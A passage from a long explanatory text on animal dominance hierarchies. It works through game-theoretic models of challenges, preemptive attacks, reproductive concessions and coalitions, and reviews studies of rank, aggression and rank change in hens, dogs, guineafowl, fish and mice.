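| Top | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.72 = 1.22 | 0.5 + 0.36 = 0.86 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.36 = 1.06 | – |
| Bottom | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With all three animals present, none can rise, because each of the lower two is only 0.2 more talented than the one directly above it. Once the middle animal leaves, the other two become neighbours. The bottom animal is 0.4 more talented than the top one, so it moves to the top, which the middle animal's presence had prevented.

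Putting the middle animal back does not restore the old order. If it re-enters at the bottom like any newcomer, the animal with a talent of 0.5 is directly above it. The difference in talent is again only 0.2, so the returning animal stays last.

A hierarchy that is stable while its membership stays the same can still be fragile when a member leaves, because one departure can set off a series of such reversals. In Pósfai and D'Souza's model, the chance that removing a random member causes at least one reversal never exceeds about 0.29. Very large groups can reach this limit, which holds for any continuous distribution of talent with no upper bound. If only talent or only seniority matters, removals cause no reversals, and the animals below move up one place.

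Animals in this model never decide whether a fight is worthwhile, and fights do them no harm. Their talent is fixed, so the model has no ageing or growth. It shows how much better a challenger must be to overtake its superior. The challenge threshold is instead the chance of winning at which a fight becomes worth the risk.

### The dominant's reason to strike first

The dominant agent may also be the one to break the order. If it expects its subordinate to overtake it, it may have a reason to attack first, even while the subordinate is still yielding. The political scientists Fearon and Powell worked out this problem for states, Powell in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

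Suppose A and B will meet twice, and each time they can divide a resource worth 10 in any proportion. If they fight at the first meeting, the winner takes the resource both times, but the fight destroys a tenth of the total value, leaving 18. A has an 80% chance of winning a fight at the first meeting, so fighting then is worth 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 to A.

If A doesn't fight, it can take all 10 at the first meeting because B is weak. At the second meeting, B is stronger and decides the split, leaving A only what it could expect to get by fighting then.

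| B's growth | A's chance of winning at the second meeting | What A gets then | A's total if it keeps the peace | A's total if it attacks now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 70% | 6.3 | 16.3 | 14.4 |
| Fast | 20% | 1.8 | 11.8 | 14.4 |

When B grows slowly, A does better to wait. When B grows quickly, A does better to attack while it is still strong.

A fight leaves B with an expected 3.6, so both would do better if A got 15 and B got 5 over the two meetings. But B has nothing more to give today, because A already takes all 10, so B would have to leave A the other 5 at the second meeting. A knows that 1.8 would then be enough to keep it from fighting, so it has no reason to trust a promise of 5. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem.

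Both sides agree about who would win now and later, so the attack does not depend on a misjudgement. According to Fearon, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, so A can have a reason to attack even if it does not fear an attack by B. He adds that the rising side may gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, because that removes the reason to attack it. Some subordinate fish do restrain their growth when a larger dominant fish is present.

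Powell gives a condition for a longer future. Suppose a fight destroys a fraction d of all future benefits, and the dominant's chance of winning is about to fall once by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, the dominant attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what the dominant gains by fighting before the change instead of after it, and the right side is what the fight destroys. If a fight destroys 10% of the benefits, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 25%, the fall must exceed 33 points. If it destroys half or more, no change can meet the condition. Destructive fights therefore protect an order from both the dominant and the subordinate, because they also raise the subordinate's challenge threshold.

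Powell shows that the same logic applies when nobody is growing. If whoever attacks first is more likely to win, waiting shifts the odds towards the rival. If a fight destroys 10%, the peace can break down when striking first instead of being struck raises a side's chance of winning by more than the same 11 points. Concessions can also shift the odds when what is conceded is a source of strength, as food is for a growing animal. A concession that shifts the odds sharply can lead to a fight, but small concessions that shift them gradually need not.

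These models assume that both sides know the odds and look ahead, and that a fight settles the matter permanently. The last assumption fits states at war better than animals in a group. A beaten subordinate often stays and keeps growing, and it can challenge again, so A gains little by attacking unless it kills, cripples or expels its rival. Even among states, Fearon doubts that this motive is often enough to cause war by itself. He thinks that German fear of Russia's growing power made war in 1914 more likely, but only in combination with other causes.

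### Concessions that grow with strength

A dominant can also keep a stronger subordinate from challenging by giving it a larger share. Biologists have studied this most closely in groups where both could breed. Their theory of reproductive skew concerns how unequally group members share reproduction.

Reeve and Keller (2001), in *Tests of Reproductive-Skew Models in Social Insects*, distinguish two kinds of concession. A staying incentive is the smallest share of reproduction that keeps a subordinate from leaving to breed alone. A peace incentive is the smallest share that keeps the subordinate from fighting to the death for control of the group's resources. The peace incentive grows with the subordinate's fighting ability.

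*Power Struggles, Dominance Testing, and Reproductive Skew* (Cant and Johnstone, 2000) gives the calculation. An established lone breeder has an output of 1, the pair together produces k, and a subordinate that leaves produces x. If the two are unrelated and the subordinate would win a fatal fight with probability f, its expected output from fighting is f, because the winner then breeds alone. A share of f/k of the pair's output gives it the same amount without a fight. With k = 1.5 and x = 0.3, the concessions are as follows.

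| Subordinate's chance of winning (f) | Share it must receive | What the dominant keeps | What the dominant expects from a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% (to prevent it leaving) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.45 | 30% | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The dominant gains by sharing reproduction in every row, even when it must give away more than half, because the pair produces more than a lone breeder. If the subordinate's presence lowers total output, k is below 1 and the dominant cannot gain this way. Reeve and Keller report that the two should then fight to the death if the subordinate is strong enough and has poor prospects elsewhere. Relatedness also matters, because killing a relative harms the killer's own genetic interest. With the values in the table, an unrelated subordinate that receives only the staying incentive gains from a fatal fight when f exceeds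 0.3. For a full sibling, related by one half, the threshold is 0.6.

These concessions remove the subordinate's reason to challenge, but they can give the dominant a reason to attack. Suppose the pair will share five breeding seasons and the subordinate's chance of winning a fight will jump from 0.2 to 0.9 after the first season. Even if the dominant keeps all the reproduction in that season, its expected total from peace is 1.5 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.9. Its expected total from a fatal fight at the start is 5 × 0.8 = 4.0, so it would do slightly better to fight at once, for the reason Fearon identified.

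Uncertainty has a similar effect. Powell points out that a side unsure of its rival's strength must choose between offering more and risking a fight. If a dominant thinks f is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, it can prevent any challenge by giving up 0.9 and keeping 0.6. If it gives up only 0.3, it keeps 1.2 half the time and expects 0.1 from a fight the other half, an average of 0.65. The smaller offer is therefore better for the dominant, even though it leads to a fatal fight half the time.

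According to Clutton-Brock (1998), the theory assumes that subordinates are useful to the dominant, that a share of reproduction makes them less likely to leave or challenge, and that the dominant can control their breeding without any loss to itself. If subordinates can breed in secret, their share reflects what they manage to take rather than what the dominant chooses to concede.

### Waiting and the threat of expulsion

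A subordinate may also hold off from challenging because it expects to inherit the top rank. Suppose the dominant's place is worth 40 over the time that remains, and a subordinate that waits has a 50% chance of outliving the dominant and inheriting with half of that time left. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10. If the loser of a fight dies, challenging is worth 40p, where p is the subordinate's chance of winning, so it pays off only when p exceeds 0.25. A subordinate with no prospect of inheriting and nothing else to lose would challenge at any p above zero. Reeve and Keller note that future inheritance can count towards a subordinate's staying incentive, so an animal that hardly breeds now may still have a good reason to stay.

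The prospect of succession keeps a hierarchy stable only as long as the subordinate expects to succeed the dominant. Waiting loses much of its value if the dominant looks likely to outlive the subordinate, or if a younger rival is rising in rank.

Cant and Johnstone found that the threat of expulsion can fail completely to deter a challenge. In one of their models, the loser of a fight over dominance must leave the group. If the dominant gives an unrelated subordinate only the minimum staying incentive, the subordinate receives no more than it could get elsewhere. It therefore loses nothing by being expelled, and any chance of winning makes a challenge worthwhile. Cant and Johnstone conclude that such groups will not last, because the subordinate keeps challenging until one of the two has to leave.

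The threat of expulsion works only if belonging to the group is worth more than living outside it. If winning a fight is worth 1 and living outside is worth 0.3, a subordinate that receives 0.4 will challenge when its chance of winning exceeds one in seven. To deter a subordinate with an even chance of winning, the dominant would have to give it 0.65. If fights were fatal, 0.5 would be enough, because a loser could not go on to breed elsewhere.

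Some dominants get others to carry out the threat. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* describes a queenless ant species in which the breeder marks a challenger with a chemical, and other workers then attack and immobilise it. A dominant with such support can deter a subordinate that would beat it in a one-on-one fight.

### Coalitions against a superior

Subordinates can also attack together. Suppose A, B and E are equally strong, and A dominates B and E. Alone, B or E would win half its fights with A, which is below the threshold of 0.6, so both yield. If their strengths add up, B and E together would win two thirds of the time. Each would then gain 0.33 on average by attacking, if they split both the resource and the harm from losing.

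An attack is worthwhile here only if the allies share the harm as well as the resource. If each ally suffers the full injury of 6 when they lose but gets only half of the resource when they win, each loses 0.67 on average by attacking. Two allies may therefore leave a superior alone even though they would probably beat it. Attacking becomes more attractive if winning instead gives each ally something it doesn't have to divide, such as a higher rank.

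A dominant agent also needs more strength to keep its rank when more subordinates can ally against it. If V = 4, C = 6, and allies split both gains and harm, A is safe from a lone subordinate as long as it is at least two thirds as strong as that subordinate. It must be at least a third stronger than each of two allies to be safe from both, and at least twice as strong as each of three to be safe from all three. A can keep its rank for years against each subordinate separately and then lose it when two of them start to cooperate, even if nobody's strength has changed.

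Allies also face a commitment problem. Once they have beaten A, nothing obliges the stronger ally to share the resource. If the weaker ally expects to become a subordinate again, it has little reason to risk challenging A. Close kinship can help because it gives each ally an interest in the other's success. Repeated past cooperation can also help.

A can also try to break up the coalition. Suppose any two of the three can drive off the third without a fight, and B and E agree to take 2 each. A can offer B 3 and keep 1. E now has nothing, so it can offer A 2 and keep 2. That leaves out B, which can then make its own offer. However the 4 is divided, some pair can do better by excluding the third animal, so no division is stable if the animals can change partners freely.

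This result assumes that allies bargain easily and lose nothing by switching alliances, which animals rarely do. Lasting alliances can make a hierarchy more stable, for example if A regularly shares with B and B helps A against E. Pósfai and D'Souza suggest that the talent term in their model can represent support from kin as well as an individual's own ability. An animal's capability then changes when a relative dies or leaves, even if the animal itself is as strong as before.

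## Whether hierarchies reduce the costs of conflict in animals

The hawk-dove game assumes that an animal that yields comes to no harm, so a dominance order in the game prevents every injury. Real subordinates may suffer pecks, chases and bites even when they yield.

A low rate of fighting in an orderly group is weak evidence by itself that hierarchy reduces the costs of conflict. A better test is to compare similar animals with and without a settled order. It also matters how much harm remains in the orderly group and which members suffer it.

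### Settled flocks and reshuffled flocks

In 1944, the American zoologists A. M. Guhl and W. C. Allee compared hens in flocks with a settled social order to hens in flocks whose order kept changing. They kept the order changing by regularly moving hens from isolation into a flock, or from one flock to another, as Guhl later explained in *Gonadal Hormones and Social Behavior in Infrahuman Vertebrates* (1961). After an initial period of adjustment, the hens in the changing flocks pecked each other more than those in the settled flocks did, as Bardth reports in *The Effects of Inbreeding on the Social Behavior of Chickens* (1963). This is evidence that a settled order reduces pecking, but Bardth does not give the size of the difference.

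Guhl and Allee changed which hens were in the flock, so the extra pecking in their changing flocks may have been hostility towards strangers. If so, it doesn't show what would happen in a group that kept its members while their ranks shifted. Van Dijkman and colleagues built up a flock of 48 hens by adding eight at a time, roughly a week apart. On the first day after each of the first three additions, they saw residents peck newcomers but no pecking among the residents or among the newcomers. The order among the residents hardly changed, and most newcomers ended up in the lower half of the flock.

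Moving a hen between flocks does not necessarily disrupt her relationships. Bardth cites an observation by Douglis that one hen could belong to as many as five flocks and hold a different rank in each. She could also recognise at least 27 other birds and respond to each according to its rank. Rotating some hens among flocks they already knew and others among strangers could separate the effects of movement and unfamiliarity. If only the second group pecked more, unfamiliarity would be the cause.

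Hens still peck each other when they are already familiar. The first eight birds in van Dijkman and colleagues' flock had lived together for about three weeks, yet they delivered 357 recorded pecks in about two and a half days, just over half of them from the two highest-ranking hens. The birds had just moved to a new pen, which may have raised the number.

Guhl noticed that pecking was especially frequent between certain pairs, and he called these antipathies. They could begin with a hard fight when the flock first formed, or later with a failed revolt. A bird that submitted passively at the first meeting might be treated with unusual tolerance. A hen that resists and loses may therefore be pecked more often long after the fight, a harm that the hawk-dove payoffs leave out.

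### Uncertain relationships in the middle of a dog pack

If a hierarchy reduces conflict because each animal knows who will yield, aggression should be more common where it is less clear who will yield. *Elevated aggression is associated with uncertainty in a network of dog dominance interactions* (Silk, Cant and colleagues, 2019) examined this in a pack of dogs in Rome. The dogs had no owners and moved and bred freely, but volunteers fed them daily. Observers watched the pack on 197 days over 13 months, and 27 dogs stayed long enough to provide sufficient data.

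The researchers recorded three kinds of behaviour separately. Aggression included growls and stares as well as chases, fights and bites. Ritualised dominance meant asserting rank without aggression, for example by standing stiffly with the tail high or placing a paw on another dog's back. Submission included cringing, retreating and exposing the belly. Silk and colleagues ranked the dogs by who submitted to whom, then tested how well those ranks predicted aggression and ritualised dominance.

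To find where the ranks predicted poorly, the researchers fitted a statistical model in which rank affected how often a dog started interactions, then compared 1,000 networks simulated from it with the real pack. The model did worst for dogs close in rank. Towards the centre of the hierarchy, when two dogs were close but not adjacent in rank, the higher-ranking one started fewer ritualised displays than the model predicted. Between immediate neighbours, the higher-ranking dog often started more than predicted.

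Aggression was more frequent near the top of the hierarchy, near the middle, and between dogs of similar rank. Silk and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy is less useful to dogs in the middle, and that a dog must pass through these ranks, where aggression is higher, to reach the top. Earlier models predicted that aggression would simply increase with rank, but they usually assumed that a few dominant animals did most of the breeding. That assumption probably does not hold for free-living dogs, because they mate promiscuously.

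Age may also explain this pattern. Adults held the top ranks and juveniles the bottom ones. The 27 dogs included eleven adults, five subadults and eleven juveniles, so if rank had strictly followed age class, the subadults would have held places 12 to 16, exactly in the middle. Subadults also directed a disproportionate share of their aggression at other subadults. The middle of this pack may have been unsettled because its members were growing up and their relative strength was changing. A pack made up only of adults might not show the same pattern.

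The direction of cause is also unclear. Doubt about which dog will yield may lead to aggression, but frequent aggression may also keep a relationship from settling. Each dog had one rank for the whole study, so two dogs that swapped ranks once, halfway through, could look much like two that never settled which of them ranked higher. The study also counted stares as aggression, so the results show where conflict was frequent but not whether it injured the dogs.

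Submission was the most orderly of the three behaviours. Within a pair it mostly went one way, while aggression showed no such tendency, so a dog that normally submitted to another could still sometimes threaten it. This supports Drews's emphasis on yielding, since a record of attacks alone would have shown less reliably which dog was dominant.

### Costly attacks on near rivals

Dogs of similar rank might fight more just because neither knows who would win. Male vulturine guineafowl, large East African birds that live in groups, have much less doubt about the outcome. The dominant male wins about 90% of encounters with the male ranked directly below him, and even more with males further down. In *Costs dictate strategic investment in dominance interactions*, Dehnen, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2022) studied whom these males attack and how.

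The researchers followed two groups of birds in Kenya, with 23 and 29 males, for about 17 months. They classed chasing another bird, grabbing it by the feathers, and spinning it round by the tail as costly to the attacker. They classed a quick peck, a gape, or driving a bird from its feeding or resting place as low-cost. Three of the researchers sorted the attacks independently and agreed on every one.

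Raw counts of attacks by difference in rank would be misleading, because a group of 23 males has 22 pairs one rank apart but only one pair 22 ranks apart. A quarter of all pairs are within three ranks, so about a quarter of attacks would fall there even if males chose lower-ranking targets at random. Birds of similar rank may also spend more time together. Dehnen and colleagues therefore compared the real record with shuffled versions, in which they replaced the target of an attack with a randomly chosen bird that had been present at the time. They also used 30% of the records to work out the ranks and the other 70% to count attacks, so that the same encounters did not determine both.

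Males directed their most demanding attacks disproportionately at males one to three ranks below them, and less demanding attacks at birds further down. We would expect this if males use demanding attacks to hold off the rivals most likely to overtake them. A chase can be long and fast, so keeping his rank uses up part of what the dominant male gains from it, even though he nearly always wins.

Dehnen and colleagues recorded who won each encounter and assumed that the winner had started it, which is reasonable when outcomes are so one-sided. A bigger gap is that the study shows where males direct costly attacks but not whether those attacks help them keep their places in the hierarchy. Testing this would mean checking whether males that chased their neighbours less were more likely to lose their places.

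### Whom animals attack across 85 species

The guineafowl's preference for near rivals is not typical of the groups that biologists have recorded. Hobson, Mønster and DeDeo (2018), in *Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies and provide evidence of group-level social information*, reanalysed records from 172 groups across 85 species. For each group, they calculated two numbers, focus and position. Focus measures how strongly attacks concentrate on opponents a certain number of ranks away. Position measures how far below the attacker those opponents rank, from near 0 for just below to near 1 for far below.

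Hobson and colleagues then simulated each group under the simplest rule, the "downward heuristic", in which an animal attacks any lower-ranking animal, no matter how far below it is. Some versions added a proportion of random attacks. If the group's real focus and position values fell within the simulated range, they assigned it to this rule. If the attacks were aimed at animals closer in rank to the attacker than in the simulations, they classed the pattern as "close competitors", and if further away, as "bullying".

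| Pattern | Preferred targets | Share of groups | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downward heuristic | Any lower-ranking animal | 77% | Mule deer |
| Close competitors | Animals just below the attacker | 13% | Monk parakeets |
| Bullying | Animals far below the attacker | 9% | Vervet monkeys |

One group did not fit any of the three patterns. Different groups of the same species could follow different patterns, so bullying is not a fixed trait of a species. Hobson and colleagues also found no consistent sign that a group's pattern depended on its size or on whether it lived in captivity.

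The 77% is probably an upper limit on the share of groups without a preference, because a group counted as following the simple rule whenever that rule could have produced its record. That would include groups whose preferences were too weak to detect. Combining different kinds of attack can also hide a preference. Dehnen and colleagues point out that if undemanding attacks are much more common than demanding ones, the total mainly reflects the undemanding ones. Animals might then appear to attack all subordinates alike even if they chase only those close to them in rank.

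An animal can single out rivals close to it in rank (the close-competitor pattern) or subordinates far below it (bullying) only if it can somehow tell them apart. Hobson and colleagues simulated groups of ten in which each member responded only to its own record of wins and losses and could not recognise opponents. When winner and loser effects were realistic and simulated groups very unlike real ones were excluded, the close-competitor pattern appeared in less than 2% of cases and bullying in at most 2.3%. Animals in groups that show these patterns probably use further information, which could be memory or something as simple as a visible signal of rank. The method can't show whether they choose their targets deliberately.

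### Why bullying matters for the claim that rank ends aggression

If high-ranking animals attacked only to settle who yields, they would have little reason to attack animals far down the hierarchy, which are the least likely to challenge them. The downward heuristic is also hard to explain this way, though less so, since it too directs attacks at animals that pose no threat. In most of the recorded groups, then, aggression goes well beyond disputes between near equals. An established order may prevent mutual fights while one-sided attacks continue.

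Silk and colleagues distinguish two functions of aggression. If animals attack to show their strength or learn a rival's, most attacks should occur between closely matched animals, where the result is in doubt. If they attack to outcompete or damage others, most attacks may occur between unequal opponents. Bullying fits the second function better, since attacking a weak animal may, for example, drive it away from food before any contest starts.

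One-sided attacks also change the subordinate's decision. Suppose an animal that yields still suffers harm worth h at each meeting. With V = 4 and C = 6, fighting is worth 10p − 6 to it, where p is its chance of winning. Yielding remains the better reply only if

h < 6 − 10p.

An equally strong subordinate does better to yield as long as the harm is below 1. For one that would win only a fifth of its fights, the limit is 4. If rank roughly follows strength, a dominant can mistreat an animal far below it much more severely than a near rival without provoking a fight. That makes bullying safe for the attacker, though it doesn't explain what the attacker gains.

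These attacks also reduce the benefit of a fixed order. For two equally strong rivals, a fixed order without attacks raises their combined payoff from 1.33 to 4 per meeting. If attacks reduce the subordinate's payoff by almost 1 per meeting, the combined payoff is only about 3. The subordinate then gets about −1, compared with 0.67 with no order, but it still yields because fighting back would be slightly worse.

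### Eggs, food and rank

Schjelderup-Ebbe thought that low rank harmed a bird's health. Strauss and colleagues quote him as saying that birds ranked below nearly all the others "are thin, restless, and often pine away". According to van Dijkman and colleagues, Sanctuary found in 1932 that hens in the top half of the peck order laid more eggs than those in the bottom half, and others confirmed it. Some low-ranking hens could hardly reach the food except at twilight, when the rest had eaten or gone to roost.

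Van Dijkman and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Low rank might reduce laying by keeping a hen from food, or poor condition might make a hen both lose contests and lay fewer eggs. One of their hens illustrates the second explanation. She arrived with a limp and a bluish comb, ate nothing, laid no eggs and ranked last of 32. When she began to recover, she started eating and laying and overtook another hen in rank.

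To separate the explanations, van Dijkman and colleagues let the order of arrival influence rank. They caught the eight hens in each group arbitrarily, so early arrivals should not have been healthier than later ones, but they tended to rank higher. High-ranking hens still laid more eggs, which makes condition alone a less likely explanation. Van Dijkman and colleagues attributed the difference to food, because other hens regularly chased the less aggressive ones away from it.

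This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but when a hen arrived did not fully determine her rank. One hen from the fourth group immediately ranked ninth out of 32, and more aggressive hens also laid more eggs. The hens' condition could still explain part of the difference.

James and Foenander (1961), in *Social behaviour studies on domestic animals. I. Hens in laying cages*, ranked neighbouring caged hens by testing them against each other in pairs. Low-ranking hens matured later, which reduced their early egg production. Once they were laying, rank did not appear to affect how intensively they laid. James and Foenander concluded that the social effect occurred only when the birds first moved into the cages. Low rank therefore seems to have harmed these hens mainly while relationships were new. This fits the idea that a settled order limits harm, although the subordinates had still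 lost the eggs they would have laid earlier.

Low-ranking hens may have suffered more in van Dijkman and colleagues' flock because all 48 birds shared one feeder. A dominant hen can guard a feeder more easily than food scattered over a field. How much low rank harms an animal therefore depends partly on how easily a dominant one can control the resource.

### Health at the top and the bottom

The disadvantages of low rank appear to vary across other species. Strauss and colleagues report that dominant animals typically have more offspring, but the strength of this link varies with how many mates are available at once and whether subordinates can leave. In some social insects, dominant individuals suppress the development of subordinates' ovaries, which can prevent subordinates from reproducing. Reviews of vertebrates have found long-term physical harm in both dominants and subordinates.

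The answer can depend on sex and on what researchers measure. Strauss and colleagues describe a long-term study in which Anderson and colleagues measured gene activity in the white blood cells, which help fight infection, of wild baboons. Gene activity in high-ranking males resembled that in low-ranking females, so rank had opposite effects in the two sexes. Rank predicted the normal activity of immune genes, but the strength of an animal's social bonds, rather than its rank, explained how strongly those genes responded to an immune challenge.

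Rank and health can affect each other, so a link between them does not show which is the cause. Researchers have avoided this problem in captive rhesus macaques by changing the animals' ranks. In one such experiment (also summarised by Strauss and colleagues), Simons and colleagues found that the aggressive and friendly behaviour that goes with rank often predicted a given outcome better than rank itself. Two animals of the same rank can therefore have quite different lives if one is attacked more or has more friendly contact.

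A hierarchy can look just as linear whether the animals at the bottom are left alone or attacked every day. Recording how often and how severely subordinates are attacked would give a better idea than linearity does of how much bullying within the hierarchy harms them.

An unstable hierarchy can change which animals suffer most. Strauss and colleagues note that how rank relates to an animal's welfare depends on how often the hierarchy changes. A dominant animal that is challenged often may have to fight for what it would otherwise get without effort. Hormone measurements in laying hens also suggest that having no established position is itself stressful. Instability may therefore narrow the welfare gap between ranks by harming dominant animals without helping subordinates.

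### A benefit to the group is not a reason to yield

Guhl described two ways in which natural selection might act on aggression. It might favor more aggressive individuals, which usually get first access to food, mates and cover. It might also favor more stable groups, which save energy and may leave more offspring. Evidence that stable groups have these advantages doesn't explain why a particular subordinate yields.

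Suppose ten hens lay five eggs each a week while their order is unsettled. Once it settles, the top five lay six each and the bottom five lay four and a half. The flock's total rises from 50 to 52.5, but half the hens are worse off. A low-ranking hen yields to avoid another beating, regardless of how many eggs the others lay. If the bottom five laid five and a half each instead, every hen would gain from the order. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by recording each hen's production, because the flock's total rises in both.

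Comparisons between groups can also mislead because peaceful groups may differ from violent ones in other ways. Guhl describes an experiment in which Calhoun set up colonies of two inbred strains of mice in identical pens. The strain that fought more bred less successfully and died off faster, but it was also more prone to tumours and fatal seizures, so fighting may not have caused the difference. Guhl and Allee's experiment with hens avoids this problem better, because they altered the flocks instead of comparing different strains.

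Captivity is a further difficulty because a penned hen cannot leave a flock that treats her badly. Her staying therefore does not show that she benefits from belonging to it, and a penned subordinate may keep yielding under conditions that would drive a wild animal away. The dogs in Rome and the guineafowl in Kenya had more freedom, but the dogs depended on people for food, and one of the two guineafowl groups lived inside a compound fenced to keep out large mammals.

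## How animal ranks change hands

In the models of rank challenges, a subordinate rises once it is strong enough. This assumes that an animal's rank is closely linked to its own qualities. Biologists have tested this by letting the same animals form a hierarchy twice.

### The same four fish, two weeks later

Chase, Tovey and colleagues (2002) studied cichlids, a family of tropical fish, in *Individual differences versus social dynamics in the formation of animal dominance hierarchies*. They put four fish together, ranked them by who attacked whom, and separated them for two weeks, long enough for the fish to forget one another. Then they put the same four back together. If size, strength or temperament decided rank, the fish should have returned to their old order.

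The old order returned in 6 of the 22 groups (27%). In 18%, all four fish took a different place, according to the *Pecking order press release* for a later paper. Four fish can be ranked in 24 ways, so random ranks would have reproduced the old order in 4% of groups and moved every fish in 37.5%. The fish's own qualities therefore had some influence on their ranks, but much of the outcome did not depend on them.

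The researchers also separated and reunited 31 pairs of fish in the same way, which provides a check on whether the fish themselves had changed during the two weeks. The same fish was dominant both times in 94% of pairs. Chase and Lindquist (2016), in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, compare these results with those of an experiment on the loser effect, also in cichlids.

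| | Isolated pairs | Pairs within groups of four | If chance decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fish dominant at both meetings | 94% | 75% | 50% |
| Earlier loser loses again | 87% | 59% | 50% |

If each of the six pairs in a group had independently repeated its result as reliably as an isolated pair, the whole order would have returned in about 69% of groups. Something about living in a group weakened the link between a fish's qualities and its rank. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Chase, Tovey and Murch, 2003) also found that dominance was less stable in groups of three or four than in isolated pairs. One possible reason is that a fish in a group may be attacked while it is still fleeing from another fish, but these figures don't show whether that is the cause.

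In groups, the loser effect was so weak that chance could explain it. This is a problem for models in which early losses build the hierarchy. Chase and Lindquist add that three prominent models of this kind poorly fit measurements from groups of four hens. The effects may matter more in other species. Franz, McLean and colleagues tested for winner and loser effects among male baboons in Amboseli, Kenya. In *Self-organizing dominance hierarchies in a wild primate population*, they reported the first evidence from a wild population that such processes help shape a hierarchy.

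An animal's rank may also depend more on its own traits, and less on chance, when group members differ in large and visible ways. *Behavioural and neural correlates of social hierarchy formation in a sex-changing fish* reports that hierarchies formed rapidly in groups of one wrasse species, and that larger fish ranked higher.

### A stable pattern with changing members

Researchers usually count the attacks within each pair over hours or days and treat the animal that attacked more often as dominant. Chase and Lindquist instead updated the hierarchy after every attack, so that only the latest one within each pair counted. They applied this method to 14 groups of four hens, each observed for 12 hours, and about half the groups became non-linear at least once. One group switched between a linear and a non-linear order five times on the first day and four times on the second.

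Under this measure, a single peck by a subordinate counts as a reversal, even if she goes back to yielding a minute later. By Drews's definition, such a peck interrupts a dominance relationship but does not end it, so the hens probably had fewer lasting rank reversals than these figures suggest.

Chase and Lindquist propose two rules to explain what they saw. Every pair in the group interacts, and triangles turn into straight lines much faster than straight lines turn into triangles. They simulated groups that followed these rules, starting from random attacks. Like the hens, the simulated groups were linear most of the time, with occasional brief non-linear periods.

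These rules restore a linear hierarchy, but the new order may differ from the old one. Suppose A dominates B and C, B dominates C, and C then attacks A. The three now form a cycle. Reversing any one of the three relationships removes the cycle, but only reversing the one between A and C restores the original order.

| Next reversal | New order |
|---|---|
| A attacks C | A, B, C |
| B attacks A | B, C, A |
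| C attacks B | C, A, B |

If all three reversals were equally likely, the old order would return only a third of the time. In the other two-thirds of cases, A would lose the top rank, although the group would be just as orderly as before. Neighbours can also swap ranks without forming a triangle. For example, if B attacks A while the original order still holds, the new order is B, A, C.

In *Networks never rest*, Chase, Coelho and colleagues (2022) followed small groups of hens, fish and mice and found this kind of change in all three. Strauss and Shizuka describe it as dynamic stability. A group can therefore remain transitive for a long time even though no member's rank is secure.

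Mice can form a new hierarchy quickly. *Rapid changes in plasma corticosterone and medial amygdala transcriptome profiles* describes an experiment in which male mice were regrouped by former rank, with top-ranking males housed only with each other and bottom-ranking males likewise. All 52 groups formed a new linear hierarchy within 70 minutes. Former top males became subordinates and some males from the bottom became dominant, so a male's role evidently depended on which males it lived with.

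### Hens before and after they mature

Researchers have generally found that hens keep their ranks once they have settled them, although Strauss and colleagues quote Schjelderup-Ebbe as writing that the order can change "if one hen rebels against her despot". Grethen, Gómez and Toscano (2023), in *Coup in the coop*, found much larger changes than that. They watched 418 hens in three pens of about 120 and three pens of 20, first at 10 to 12 weeks of age and again at 24 weeks, when most were laying. Apart from a few deaths, the groups stayed the same, but at 17 weeks they all moved to larger pens with nest boxes, as hens do on commercial farms.

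Only two of the small pens had enough recorded encounters in both periods for a direct comparison. Each had an orderly hierarchy in both periods, but the order changed. The correlation between a hen's early and later rank, which would be 1 if every hen had kept her place, was 0.12 in one pen and 0.42 in the other. Hens moved an average of six places in the first pen and four in the second, compared with the 6.65 expected from shuffling 20 hens at random. In both pens the top young hen fell to the lowest ranks, and the second and third hens rose to the top.

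Some of this mismatch comes from measurement error. When Grethen and colleagues randomly split the records of a single period in half and ranked the hens separately from each half, the two rankings correlated at only 0.43 to 0.73. After a standard correction for this error, the expected correlation between periods is only about 0.7 even if every hen kept her rank. The correlation of 0.12 in one pen is far below that. The 0.42 in the other pen is not clearly below it with 20 hens, so the evidence for a general reshuffle is much stronger in the first pen.

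The large pens provide some support, although the hens there had too few early encounters to be ranked reliably. Of the 83 young hens with the most wins in those pens, ten later ranked in the top tenth and eight in the bottom tenth, close to what chance would produce. Hens that had both won and lost often when young tended to rank high later. Grethen and colleagues suggest that these hens had kept challenging their superiors, but a few hens with extreme records probably account for the pattern.

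Between the two periods the hens matured, started laying and changed pens, and nobody recorded their encounters. The study therefore can't show which of these changes upset the hierarchy. Van Dijkman and colleagues found that hens that arrived earlier tended to rank higher, so the order in which the hens entered the new pens might have mattered. But moving a small group took less than five minutes, which gave the first arrivals little time to establish themselves.

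Combining the two periods would have hidden the change. On the scale that Grethen and colleagues used, steepness in one pen was 1.35 when the hens were young and 1.87 when they were mature, but 0.17 when the records were combined. If ranks change between periods, a group with a clear hierarchy in each can appear to have almost none in the combined records. The same problem could affect any study that gives each animal a single rank for many months.

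### Reef fish that stop growing

A hen has little control over how fast she matures, but some fish can slow their own growth. Clownfish live in groups on a single sea anemone. The largest fish is the breeding female, followed by a slightly smaller breeding male and several still smaller fish that do not breed. Mongabay's *When heat waves hit, clownfish shrink to survive, study finds* (2025) explains that subordinates stay small to avoid eviction, which would kill them. Buston (2003), in *Size and growth modification in clownfish*, found that each subordinate adjusts its growth to keep a size gap between itself and the fish directly above it.

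*The threat of punishment enforces peaceful cooperation and stabilizes queues in a coral-reef fish* (Wong, Buston and colleagues, 2007) reports a study of a goby with a similar way of life, also described in Reef Builders' *Coral reef fish starve themselves to maintain social order* (2007). The researchers marked females individually, ranked them, and measured them again six months later. Subordinates much smaller than the next-largest fish grew quickly at first, but their growth slowed or stopped as they approached 95% of that fish's size. If size here means length and the two fish have the same shape, the subordinate then weighs about 86% as much as its superior.

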